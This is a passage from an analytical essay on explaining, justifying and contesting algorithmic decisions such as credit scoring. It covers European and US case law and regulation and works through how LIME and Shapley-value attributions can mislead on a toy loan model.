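Pamuk's example is child protection, where some American authorities use algorithms to estimate a child's risk of harm at home. She imagines such a system telling parents what they must do to keep their child or get the child back. It might tell them to arrive on time for appointments, but also to give up alcohol, get mental health treatment or move house. Parents would try to comply even if they could not see what the instructions had to do with their child's safety, and most of the families receiving them would be poor.

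Pamuk considers instructions from an algorithm worse for parents than instructions from a social worker, because parents can argue with a social worker, whose demands are also more likely to make sense to them. Pamuk also says that people who follow the algorithm's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

The objection is strongest where the stakes are high and people cannot turn to another decision-maker. Parents cannot choose another child protection agency, whereas a refused borrower can often try another lender. Giving people several counterfactuals would reduce the selector's power. So would letting them ask the model their own "what if" questions, as Huang and Grote propose, though each answer can also leak information about the model or its data. Neither change would let parents dispute whether moving house should count at all, because a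 counterfactual only shows what would change the decision under the existing rule.

### The workings of the model

A more demanding proposal is to disclose to the public how the model works, meaning its architecture, its parameters, and how much each input contributes to its outputs. People could then look for errors and bias, criticise the government or company using the model, and appeal decisions on better grounds.

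Pamuk objects that most people cannot read this material, so they come to depend on experts who can. Officials often do not understand the systems they use either, and they hire outside developers to interpret them, often the same ones who designed the tools. These experts decide what to emphasise and simplify, and they also have to decide what counts as bias, which is partly a moral question that nobody appointed them to settle. Disclosure meant to make officials accountable to the public can therefore create a group of unaccountable intermediaries.

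The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores children referred to a Pennsylvania county's child welfare service, shows how this can happen even when an institution is unusually open. The county made much of its data public, described its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch its staff at work. By Pamuk's account, experts then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and evaluators commissioned by the county found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, and found that staff had reduced these disparities only because they distrusted the tool. Another critic concluded that it discriminated against the poor. No democratic body has resolved the dispute.

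This failure is less complete than Pamuk suggests. Without the county's openness, outsiders would have had to rely on the designers' own claims. Depending on experts is also hard to avoid, as when people rely on an accident investigator. Who pays the experts and whether anybody has to act on their findings matter much more. Pamuk herself considers disclosure useful when other institutions check the experts' power. In Allegheny, no forum was responsible for deciding what the competing findings meant for the tool.

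### Justifying the system

*Explanation < Justification* (Gillis and Simons, 2019) argues that most demands for explanation are about the wrong thing. In its example, someone wakes up in hospital after a car crash and asks why it happened. A report by the bed describes the forces that loosened the front wheel and the particles of the barrier meeting the polymers of the car door. The report may be true, but the patient wanted Ford to justify how the wheel could come off a month after Ford serviced the car.

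Gillis and Simons give a similar example about Facebook. Suppose the company built a tool that let users change their recorded sex, location or interests and see how their News Feed changed. Users might learn something about how the feed sorts people, but not why the company chose to rank posts by engagement. Gillis and Simons suspect the tool would suit Facebook, because users who felt they understood the feed might stop asking about that choice.

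They would have the institution justify its choices in designing and using the system, and do so to a regulator with the power and resources to respond. At a minimum the regulator should ask about the following, and ask for reasons each time:

- the goals of the decision procedure and the company policies that constrain it
- how the company defined the outcome the model predicts
- how it selected, built and labelled the training data
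- which inputs it included or left out
- how human discretion and the model interact, and what this does to decisions overall

The definition of the outcome a model predicts can by itself determine who gets a loan. A lender might define a bad borrower as anyone who ever pays late, or only as someone who never repays the money. A model trained on the first definition will reject more people who would have repaid in full.

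A regulator can see patterns across thousands of decisions that no applicant could find in her own, and it can act when no individual would find it worth the trouble. But the public may have little say. Gillis and Simons acknowledge that institutions can hold others to account without being democratic themselves, as central banks and financial regulators do, and they leave that problem for another occasion.

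Pamuk, who writes about governments, wants the public to be the forum. She distinguishes five things that an institution could justify:

1. why a particular case received the decision it did
2. why the decision rule is justified
3. why the system aims at a particular measure
4. how, and how well, its developers trained it to achieve that aim
5. what the system does to relations between people and to the distribution of benefits and burdens

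In her view, counterfactuals and disclosure of the model address only the first two. She wants officials to concentrate on the other three, because people can judge these without understanding the model. In 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke their visas. A counterfactual might tell a student which phrases, if left out, would have saved the visa. That would mostly teach other students to watch what they say. Pamuk would want the government to disclose how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used to train the tool, and how it weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser. Citizens could use those answers to press officials through hearings, protests and elections. Public pressure had consequences in 2020, when anger at the British government's exam-grading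 algorithm led senior officials to resign.

Scholars also disagree about what makes such a justification good enough. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns requires institutions to appeal to values that nobody could reasonably reject. Pamuk objects that this treats citizens as an audience. She would let officials appeal to controversial and even partisan values, and let the political process decide whether to accept them.

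Binns's standard has an advantage when a majority would accept a system that is unfair to a minority. Most voters in a Finnish town might accept a credit score that took points off speakers of a minority language, but those speakers could reasonably reject it. Pamuk leaves violations of rights to the courts, so in practice the two views could be combined, with courts ruling out systems that violate rights and politics deciding among the rest. Somebody would still have to decide which objections are reasonable, and Pamuk would presumably call this a political decision too.

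### Reasons given after the fact

Justification can also concern a decision about a single borrower. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues for "justifiable" AI in credit scoring. He thinks technical explanations give consumers very little they can act on, so lenders that provide them comply with the law in form only. Like Tajouri and colleagues, he separates explaining a decision from justifying it. Judges aren't expected to describe their brain activity, but a judge who relies on an expert must do more than report that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should likewise do more than report the score. It should set out the facts, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument that connects them to the decision, so that the borrower can challenge any step and a supervisor can check it.

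Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They compare the review of algorithmic decisions to an appeal, in which the higher court examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not try to find out what motivated the judge. In their view, people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

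But good reasons are easy to supply after a decision. The Finnish lender could have written an impeccable letter about prudent lending even though its score deducted points for the applicant's mother tongue. Babic and colleagues admit that an appeal court would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. A forbidden input seems closer to a bribe than to a judge's passing mood, and nobody can detect it by reading the letter. Górski hopes to have language models draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, which would make persuasive letters even easier to produce.

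A justification needs at least a modest explanation of how the decision was made. Someone has to check that the decision depended on the reasons in the letter, for instance by submitting altered applications and seeing whether the outcome changes.

### A justified system and a wrong decision

Even an honest justification of a system may not cover every decision made with it. Babic and colleagues discuss Tom, whom an algorithm has placed 57th in a queue of 100 people waiting for a kidney. In their extreme case, the top half of the queue is fifty older white patients in poor health, and the bottom half is fifty younger black patients in good health, including Tom. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place by the outcome. If the hospital had drawn lots, someone might still defend the result because the process was fair, though they think lots would ordinarily be the wrong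 way to allocate organs. They leave open whether to judge the process or the outcome, and suspect that the answer depends on the setting.

But a hospital's process and overall distribution could both be fair, and it could still put Tom in the wrong place because a laboratory mixed up his blood test. As the scorecard shows, whether justifying the system also justifies a mistaken decision depends on the kind of mistake.

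Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants who score 4 would fail to repay, and the lender has convincingly defended refusing anyone whose risk is above 20%. The lender will refuse all 100, including the 70 who would have repaid. Those 70 refusals will be mistakes in hindsight, but the lender cannot know in advance which applicants would repay, and its defence of the threshold justifies refusing them all.

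A justified system can still make an unjustified decision, however, as it did for the applicant with the clerical error. She did not miss a payment, so her true score is 7 and she qualifies for the loan under the lender's own rule. The case for the system assumed accurate records, so once she has corrected hers, it supports approving her.

A third applicant did miss a payment, because she was unconscious in hospital. The lender applied its rule correctly to accurate facts, but she may still have a fair complaint that the rule should allow exceptions. Her complaint is about the system's design, although it took an individual case to reveal the problem.

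Disclosure must therefore still include some justification of particular decisions, Pamuk's first item. A public defence of a credit system should explain how the lender finds and corrects individual mistakes. To limit the burden, Babic and colleagues suggest that institutions justify very sensitive decisions about scarce resources, such as medical care, to the people affected. For less sensitive decisions, people could apply for a justification, much as they might appeal.

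### Blame and compensation

When a wrong decision causes harm, a court may have to decide who was at fault and who should pay. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that these two questions require different information and that the answer to one does not imply the answer to the other.

A company can owe compensation without being to blame. Under strict liability, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain, a manufacturer has to compensate someone injured by a badly designed product, no matter how the manufacturer chose the design. The law puts the burden of testing on manufacturers because they have the resources and expertise for it. On the other hand, a lender that recklessly uses an untested model may be to blame even if, by luck, it harms nobody and owes no compensation.

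To assign blame, a forum needs to know what people knew, what they should have known, and what they could have done about it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that not understanding something does not necessarily remove responsibility when an organisation had an obligation to find out. An organisation that could not foresee what an opaque model would do may therefore still be responsible, because using the model without understanding it may be what the organisation did wrong.

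A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth shows that an argument about blame may depend very little on a model's inner workings. According to *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), the plaintiffs say that a tool called nH Predict denied patients care that their doctors had approved. They allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

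A court could investigate most of this without learning how nH Predict weighs its inputs. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over its policies, staff training materials and performance records, and documents showing how its internal AI review board worked. These documents could help show what managers knew and whether reviewers were really free to disagree with the tool.

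Compensation requires evidence that the person suffered a loss and that the decision caused it. It also requires a rule about who pays. For the refused applicant, rerunning the application with the correct record shows that the error caused the refusal. This test would work just as well on a model that nobody understood.

Opacity causes more difficulty when several parties contributed to the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) treats attribution, causation and apportionment as separate inquiries, and considers whose intention, at which stage of a model's development, did most to make the output possible. If the fault could lie in a supplier's data, a developer's training method or a lender's settings, someone may have to examine the model to decide how much each should pay. The applicant need not wait for that, because a legal system could make the lender pay her first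 and let it recover the money from the others later.

The table shows how this applies to her case. If the lender replaced its scorecard with a complex model, the technical auditor would still be the only forum that needed access to the model's internals.

| Forum | Question about the refusal | Least information that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant, checking the decision | Did the lender make a mistake about her? | The facts it used, and which of them counted against her |
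| The applicant, planning to reapply | What could she change? | Several counterfactuals about things within her control |
| An appeal body | Should the lender reverse this decision? | Evidence that she made the payment, and her score with the record corrected |
| An equality ombudsman | Did her sex or language affect the result? | The list of inputs, results for applications that differ only in those respects, and approval rates by group |
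| A financial regulator | Is the scoring system justified? | The lender's aims, its definition of a bad borrower, its data, its error rates and the role of its staff, with reasons |
| A technical auditor | Does the software have a fault? | Access to the model, its code and its logs |
| A court, on blame | Who knew, or should have known, that the record was wrong? | Complaints, warnings and staff instructions, with dates |
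| A court, on compensation | Who must pay for her loss? | Proof of the loss, the rerun score and the rule that allocates the cost |
| The public and the legislature | Should lenders score people this way? | A plain statement of the system's purpose and of who gains and loses by it |

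## What does the law require?

A rejected loan applicant's legal right to an explanation depends on where she lives and how much of the decision a machine made. In the European Union, she may be entitled to learn how her data led to the result. In the United States, the lender must tell her its main reasons but doesn't have to say much about how it reached them. Neither system entitles her to see the model itself, although Spain's Supreme Court has ordered the government to release the source code of one program.

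### When the European right applies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the main European law on explaining automated decisions. As Rijo sets out in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on contract or consent, the person can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the decision about her or just a general description of the system.

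The word "solely" gave credit bureaus a loophole. A bureau could say it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision, while the bank referred the customer back to the bureau. Beata Hubrig calls this organised irresponsibility in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a commentary published on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org.

On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The bureau must then provide the explanation, which makes sense because that company may not know how the bureau calculated the score.

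### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court still had to decide what the explanation should contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute went through several bodies.

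An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the bureau had broken the GDPR by neither giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor adequately explaining why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this decision did not know what to make the bureau do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm or a description of every step in the calculation does not meet this standard, because neither is concise or intelligible enough.

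The Court reasoned that the customer needs the information to exercise her rights under Article 22 to give her point of view and contest the decision, since she cannot do either well without understanding the decision. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the explanation should let her check whether the data were accurate and the processing lawful. This reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy, but it covers only automated decisions.

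The Court also suggested telling the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is roughly what Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals do. The consumer-law commentary presents this as part of the required explanation, but the press release says only that it "could in particular be appropriate", so a company may be able to comply in another way.

The scorecard lender could probably comply with a short letter. A lender with a complex model has a harder task, because it must simplify the procedure and still describe the one it applied.

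### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its logic was a trade secret. Austrian law partly supported the company, since it generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like this, though it also does not entitle the customer to everything she asks for. A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, or protected data about third parties, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* reports that this weighing should not result in a refusal to tell her anything.

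This arrangement is sensible for accountability because the company can no longer judge its own claim to secrecy. But the applicant may have to trust a body that has seen information she has not. The Court also left open how much weight trade secrets deserve, so authorities in different countries could easily weigh them differently.

Austrian authorities acted on the ruling quickly. The data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with it.

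### What SCHUFA has to explain

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles in four cases against SCHUFA, which it decided on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In October 2023 a man received a letter listing every score SCHUFA had sent its customers about him over the previous twelve months, with ratings for types of data such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history. The letter did not explain why his estimated probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43% in scores requested by the same bank.

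The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to give him the weights of the criteria that most influenced his score and to explain how informative the score was. It did not order the bureau to disclose its algorithm. The Federal Court set this decision aside and sent all four cases back to Dresden. SCHUFA won its appeals, but the written reasons are less favorable to it than the outcome.

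SCHUFA won mainly because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had affected the man. The Federal Court held that he has a right to an explanation of the calculation only if a third party relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract with him. This requirement may exclude the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and does not send to third parties.

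A refused customer can rarely find out how a bank made its decision, so the Federal Court made it easier to prove that the score mattered. The customer has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision followed at about the same time. The court will then presume that the decision rested largely on the score, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

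Once the right applies, SCHUFA has to do more than list types of data with ratings running from "++" down to a minus. On Pfitzer's account, it must explain:

- the criteria it used to arrive at each rating
- how it weighs the types of data against each other
- obvious puzzles, such as very different scores for the same person

SCHUFA does not have to supply the formula. The court rejected its general objection that such explanations would disclose a trade secret, and added that even a real trade secret is not absolutely protected. A court or regulator has to weigh the trade secret in each case, as the Court of Justice had said.

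The Federal Court also held that the GDPR gives no right to be told how scientifically robust a scoring model is. The claimant can find out how SCHUFA weighed his credit history, but he cannot use his right of access to make SCHUFA show that the weighting predicts anything. The information he can get leaves out most of what Gillis and Simons want from a justification of the system. The court probably interpreted the right of access correctly, since it is a right to information about oneself. Somebody else therefore has to ask about the model's quality.

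Hubrig objects that people now get an explanation only after they have suffered harm. In her view, the court has turned a tool for self-determination into one for limiting damage. She is right when it comes to people who want to plan ahead. Someone who hopes to apply for a mortgage in three years has good reason to ask now how the bureau weighs credit cards, but this right will not help him until a bank has turned him down.

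The objection is weaker where the aim is to correct errors. The rest of Article 15 lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them, even if they have not been refused anything, and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. The scorecard applicant could have found the false missed payment before she applied if she had asked to see her data.

SCHUFA began moving to a new score in spring 2026, which it presents as more transparent. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. The judgments still matter because their interpretation of the GDPR applies beyond SCHUFA's old formula.

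An earlier lower-court judgment, LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), requires a more precise explanation. The defendant must state, for each item of data it used, what the score would have been without that item. For the scorecard applicant, the missed payment would carry the note "without this entry, 7 instead of 4", so she would know which entry to check.

The Bayreuth court also recognized that leaving out items one at a time can hide their effect. Suppose a bureau deducts three points for any record of missed payments, whether the person missed one or five. If somebody has two on file, leaving out either one doesn't change the score. The court therefore ordered the defendant to group similar items and give the score without the whole group. This method works less well for facts that everyone has, such as income. It is unclear what an applicant's score "without income" would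 mean, and entering zero would give an absurd answer.

Customers do not always have to sue the bureau themselves. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the data protection commissioner in Hesse must use supervisory powers to make SCHUFA meet its duty to give access.

### The Uber fine

A company can also break these rules without anybody asking how its model works. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine against Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the fine was for violating Article 22 and Article 13, the second of which covers what companies must tell people when collecting their data. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that it is the second-largest penalty under the GDPR so far.

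Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch regulator examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022 and found that Uber had not properly informed the drivers or provided adequate human review. Uber has appealed (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

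The violations concerned a lack of information and human review. Even with a perfect explanation of the fraud model, a driver could have lost his income without anyone looking at his case. If the fine survives the appeal, it will be strong evidence that a regulator can impose serious consequences without a full explanation of a model. However, drivers had to wait a long time, since the fine came four years after the end of the period under investigation.

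Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, human involvement must be more than "a token review", so Article 22 still applies if an employee approves whatever the software recommends. The United Kingdom has since loosened its own version of the rule. According to Rijo, British law has permitted significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026 as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter treatment for sensitive data such as health records.

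### Three European provisions

Two newer EU laws add rights to explanation. Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive covers lenders' assessments of whether a consumer can repay. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
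|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the processing, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
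| What it must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | What part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and the decision's main elements |
| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, with the complication described below |

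Suppose a loan officer reads the applicant's score, thinks about it and turns her down. The decision is no longer solely automated, so the GDPR may not entitle her to an explanation of the logic. Article 18 still covers her, because the assessment *involved* automated processing. It also lets her give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. This is much more useful than an explanation alone, because the person who explains the refusal also has to reconsider it.

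But Article 18 covers only consumer credit, so it would not normally help somebody refused an ordinary phone contract, like the customer in the Austrian case. It is also part of a directive, which each country has to write into national law. The deadline for that was 20 November 2025, a year before the rules had to apply. Germany missed it, and a parliamentary committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

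Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" but focuses on the AI system's role, which could be less informative than the procedure and principles that the Court of Justice requires under the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It might not cover the scorecard, because the AI Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act would cover a lender that switched from a hand-written scorecard to machine learning.

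Under the AI Act as originally adopted, most provisions, including Article 86, apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus package, that postpone the main rules for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The postponement concerns Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, 16 months before those rules.

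However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't apply to any system before then. An applicant could reply that the list of systems is already in the Act and that the legislators would have expressly postponed her right if they had wanted to. Until a court decides, she would be better off relying on the GDPR or Article 18.

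### Source code in Spain

Under all three provisions, the explanation goes to the person affected. Spain's Supreme Court dealt with a different kind of claim in September 2025. The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a non-profit that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing eligible people and asked for its source code. The government resisted, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts sided with it.

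The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access. It treated the request as an exercise of the public's right to information held by the state and saw public scrutiny of such programs as part of democratic control. It weighed intellectual property and security against disclosure but found that they did not outweigh it in this case.

This ruling is consistent with the Court of Justice's view that an algorithm is not an adequate explanation, because the two courts were considering different audiences. A phone customer needs an explanation she can understand, whereas Civio wanted to check whether the program followed the law, and it had people who could read code.

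The kind of program also matters. Parliament and the government had already published the rules for who qualifies for the discount, so anyone with the code can check it against them line by line. A machine-learning model's code would not allow this check, because the criteria it learned are in its parameters. A private lender's position also differs from that of a ministry, which exercises public power under rules that citizens are entitled to know.

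### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The duty applies to decisions by loan officers as well as algorithms, so it does not hold machines to a stricter standard than people.

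The applicant gets a brief explanation. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence." But it must name the factors that actually mattered, even if she cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan.

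For scoring systems, the commentary suggests two ways to pick the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. These are feature attributions, so the choice of reference group matters here too. Suppose the figures for the scorecard are as follows:

| Factor | Her points | Average at the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
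|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Years at address | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on missed payments, by 2.4 points, so the notice would list that first. Compared with people at the pass mark, she is one point behind on income and one on years at her address, but level on missed payments. The notice would then give income and length of residence as the reasons, and she would not learn about the false entry. The commentary allows both methods.

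The Fair Credit Reporting Act also gives her some protection. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

Complex models make it hard to comply, because a lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone cannot name the principal reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance saying that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if their models are too complicated to understand. Its 2023 guidance added that lenders could not tick the nearest item on the regulator's sample form if the real reason was something else, such as a detail of the applicant's shopping.

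The Bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with dozens of others, but the rules they interpreted did not change. Regulation B still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complex models, so the 2022 position remains the more natural interpretation. However, the withdrawal suggests that the Bureau is less likely to enforce it.

Some states are going beyond credit. Colorado's SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the state's 2024 AI Act with a narrower law. It focuses on telling people when automated technology contributes to an important decision about them and, if the decision goes against them, explaining in plain language what part the technology played. It also provides for correcting wrong data and for human review. Duties under California's rules on automated decisions start the same day.

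### Law and explanation methods

Legislators and judges have mostly described what an explanation should achieve and left engineers to work out how to produce it. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues examined whether the available methods can do this. They identified the properties an explanation would need under each of several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors.

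They found that the requirements differ from one area to the next, so no single kind of explanation will satisfy them all. A director who must check whether a model's advice is plausible needs a different explanation from a customer contesting a refusal. They also concluded that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially on correctness (whether the explanation accurately describes the model) and on estimates of how confident anyone should be in it.

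Correctness is the more serious problem under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. A credit bureau could use a post-hoc method to produce a short, clear and plausible letter, and the customer could not tell whether the letter described the procedure the bureau actually applied.

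## Do explanation methods show why a model decided as it did?

Researchers call a post-hoc explanation faithful if it is true of the model. We can check this with an invented model simple enough to understand fully. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a model that starts everyone at 10 points. It subtracts 2 for a missed payment, 1 for less than five years at the same address, and 3 more for anyone with both. The pass mark is 8. The applicant with the false missed payment on her file has been at her address for three years, so she scores 10 − 2 − 1 − 3 = 4. The two inputs interact, since a missed payment lowers the score by 2 points for someone with at least five years at the same address and by 5 for anyone else. Assume that the person explaining the refusal cannot see this rule.

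### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the ability to submit applications and read the scores. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file, each with some of her details changed.
2. Submit every copy to the model and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks the further the copy is from her real file.
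4. Fit a simple rule, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the recorded scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple rule g that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z runs over the altered copies, w(z) is a copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the rule short.

The applicant has only two details to change, so four applications cover every possibility. Suppose each change halves the weight.

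| Application | Model's score | Weight | Fitted rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her file as it stands | 4 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Missed payment removed | 9 | ½ | 8.3 |
| Five years at her address | 8 | ½ | 7.3 |
| Both changes | 10 | ¼ | 11.3 |

The best-fitting rule starts at 11.3 and subtracts 4 for the missed payment and 3 for the short stay. It ranks the two factors correctly. But a weighted sum of the two cannot include the extra 3 points that the model deducts when both are present, so the fit spreads those points across its other terms. This matters near the pass mark. After two more years at her address, she would score 8 and get the loan, but the fitted rule gives her 7.3, which is below the pass mark.

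The penalties also depend on how fast the weights shrink, which somebody has to choose. They are 3.5 and 2.5 if all four applications count equally, but 5 and 4 if the application with both changes doesn't count. Real files have many more details, so LIME uses a random sample of altered copies, often thousands, and a second run can produce a somewhat different rule. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that when a model is highly irregular even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful simple rule. They suggested estimating how well the rule fits and telling the user.

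### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted a more principled way to divide the credit. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to share out a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. The value for input i is

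φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's score for an application with the applicant's own values for the inputs in S and reference values for the rest. In effect, the formula switches the inputs from the reference values to hers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each switch does.

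Take a reference applicant with no missed payments and ten years at one address, who scores 10.

- If the missed payment goes in first, the score drops from 10 to 8, and the address then takes it from 8 to 4.
- If the address goes in first, the score drops from 10 to 9, and the missed payment then takes it from 9 to 4.

The missed payment therefore gets the average of −2 and −5, which is −3.5. The address gets the average of −4 and −1, which is −2.5. Together they account for the 6-point difference between the two applicants.

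Lundberg and Lee showed that among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions add up to the model's output, an absent input has a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that input's effect larger. They also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values.

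None of this settles which reference to use. The lender would approve all three of the people below.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Missed payment | Short stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, ten years at address | 10 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| One missed payment, ten years at address | 8 | 0 | −4 |
| No missed payment, three years at address | 9 | −5 | 0 |

The scorecard attributions also changed with the reference applicant, but a missed payment always lowered the score by 3 points. In this model, the effect of one input depends on the other, so even an exact Shapley value can mislead. If the applicant takes the value of −3.5 to mean that the false entry lowered her score by 3.5 points, she will expect a corrected score of 7.5, just short of the pass mark, and may not bother to complain, although her corrected score is 9. The Bayreuth court's requirement to state what the score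 would be without each entry would have given her the right figure, because it involves rerunning the model instead of dividing up credit among the inputs.

SHAP software usually compares the applicant with a background dataset, replacing "absent" inputs with other people's values. If it treats the inputs as independent, it may run the model on a 20-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years. The model's outputs for impossible applications are poor evidence of how it treats real ones. Exact calculation is also impractical for many models, because 30 inputs have over a billion subsets, so the software has to estimate.

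### Tests of faithfulness, stability and agreement

Researchers have no true explanation to compare an attribution with, except in invented examples, so they test attributions indirectly. One test resets a model's inputs to baseline values, starting with the inputs the attribution method ranked highest, and measures how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is good, resetting inputs in that order should change the prediction more than resetting them in a random order.

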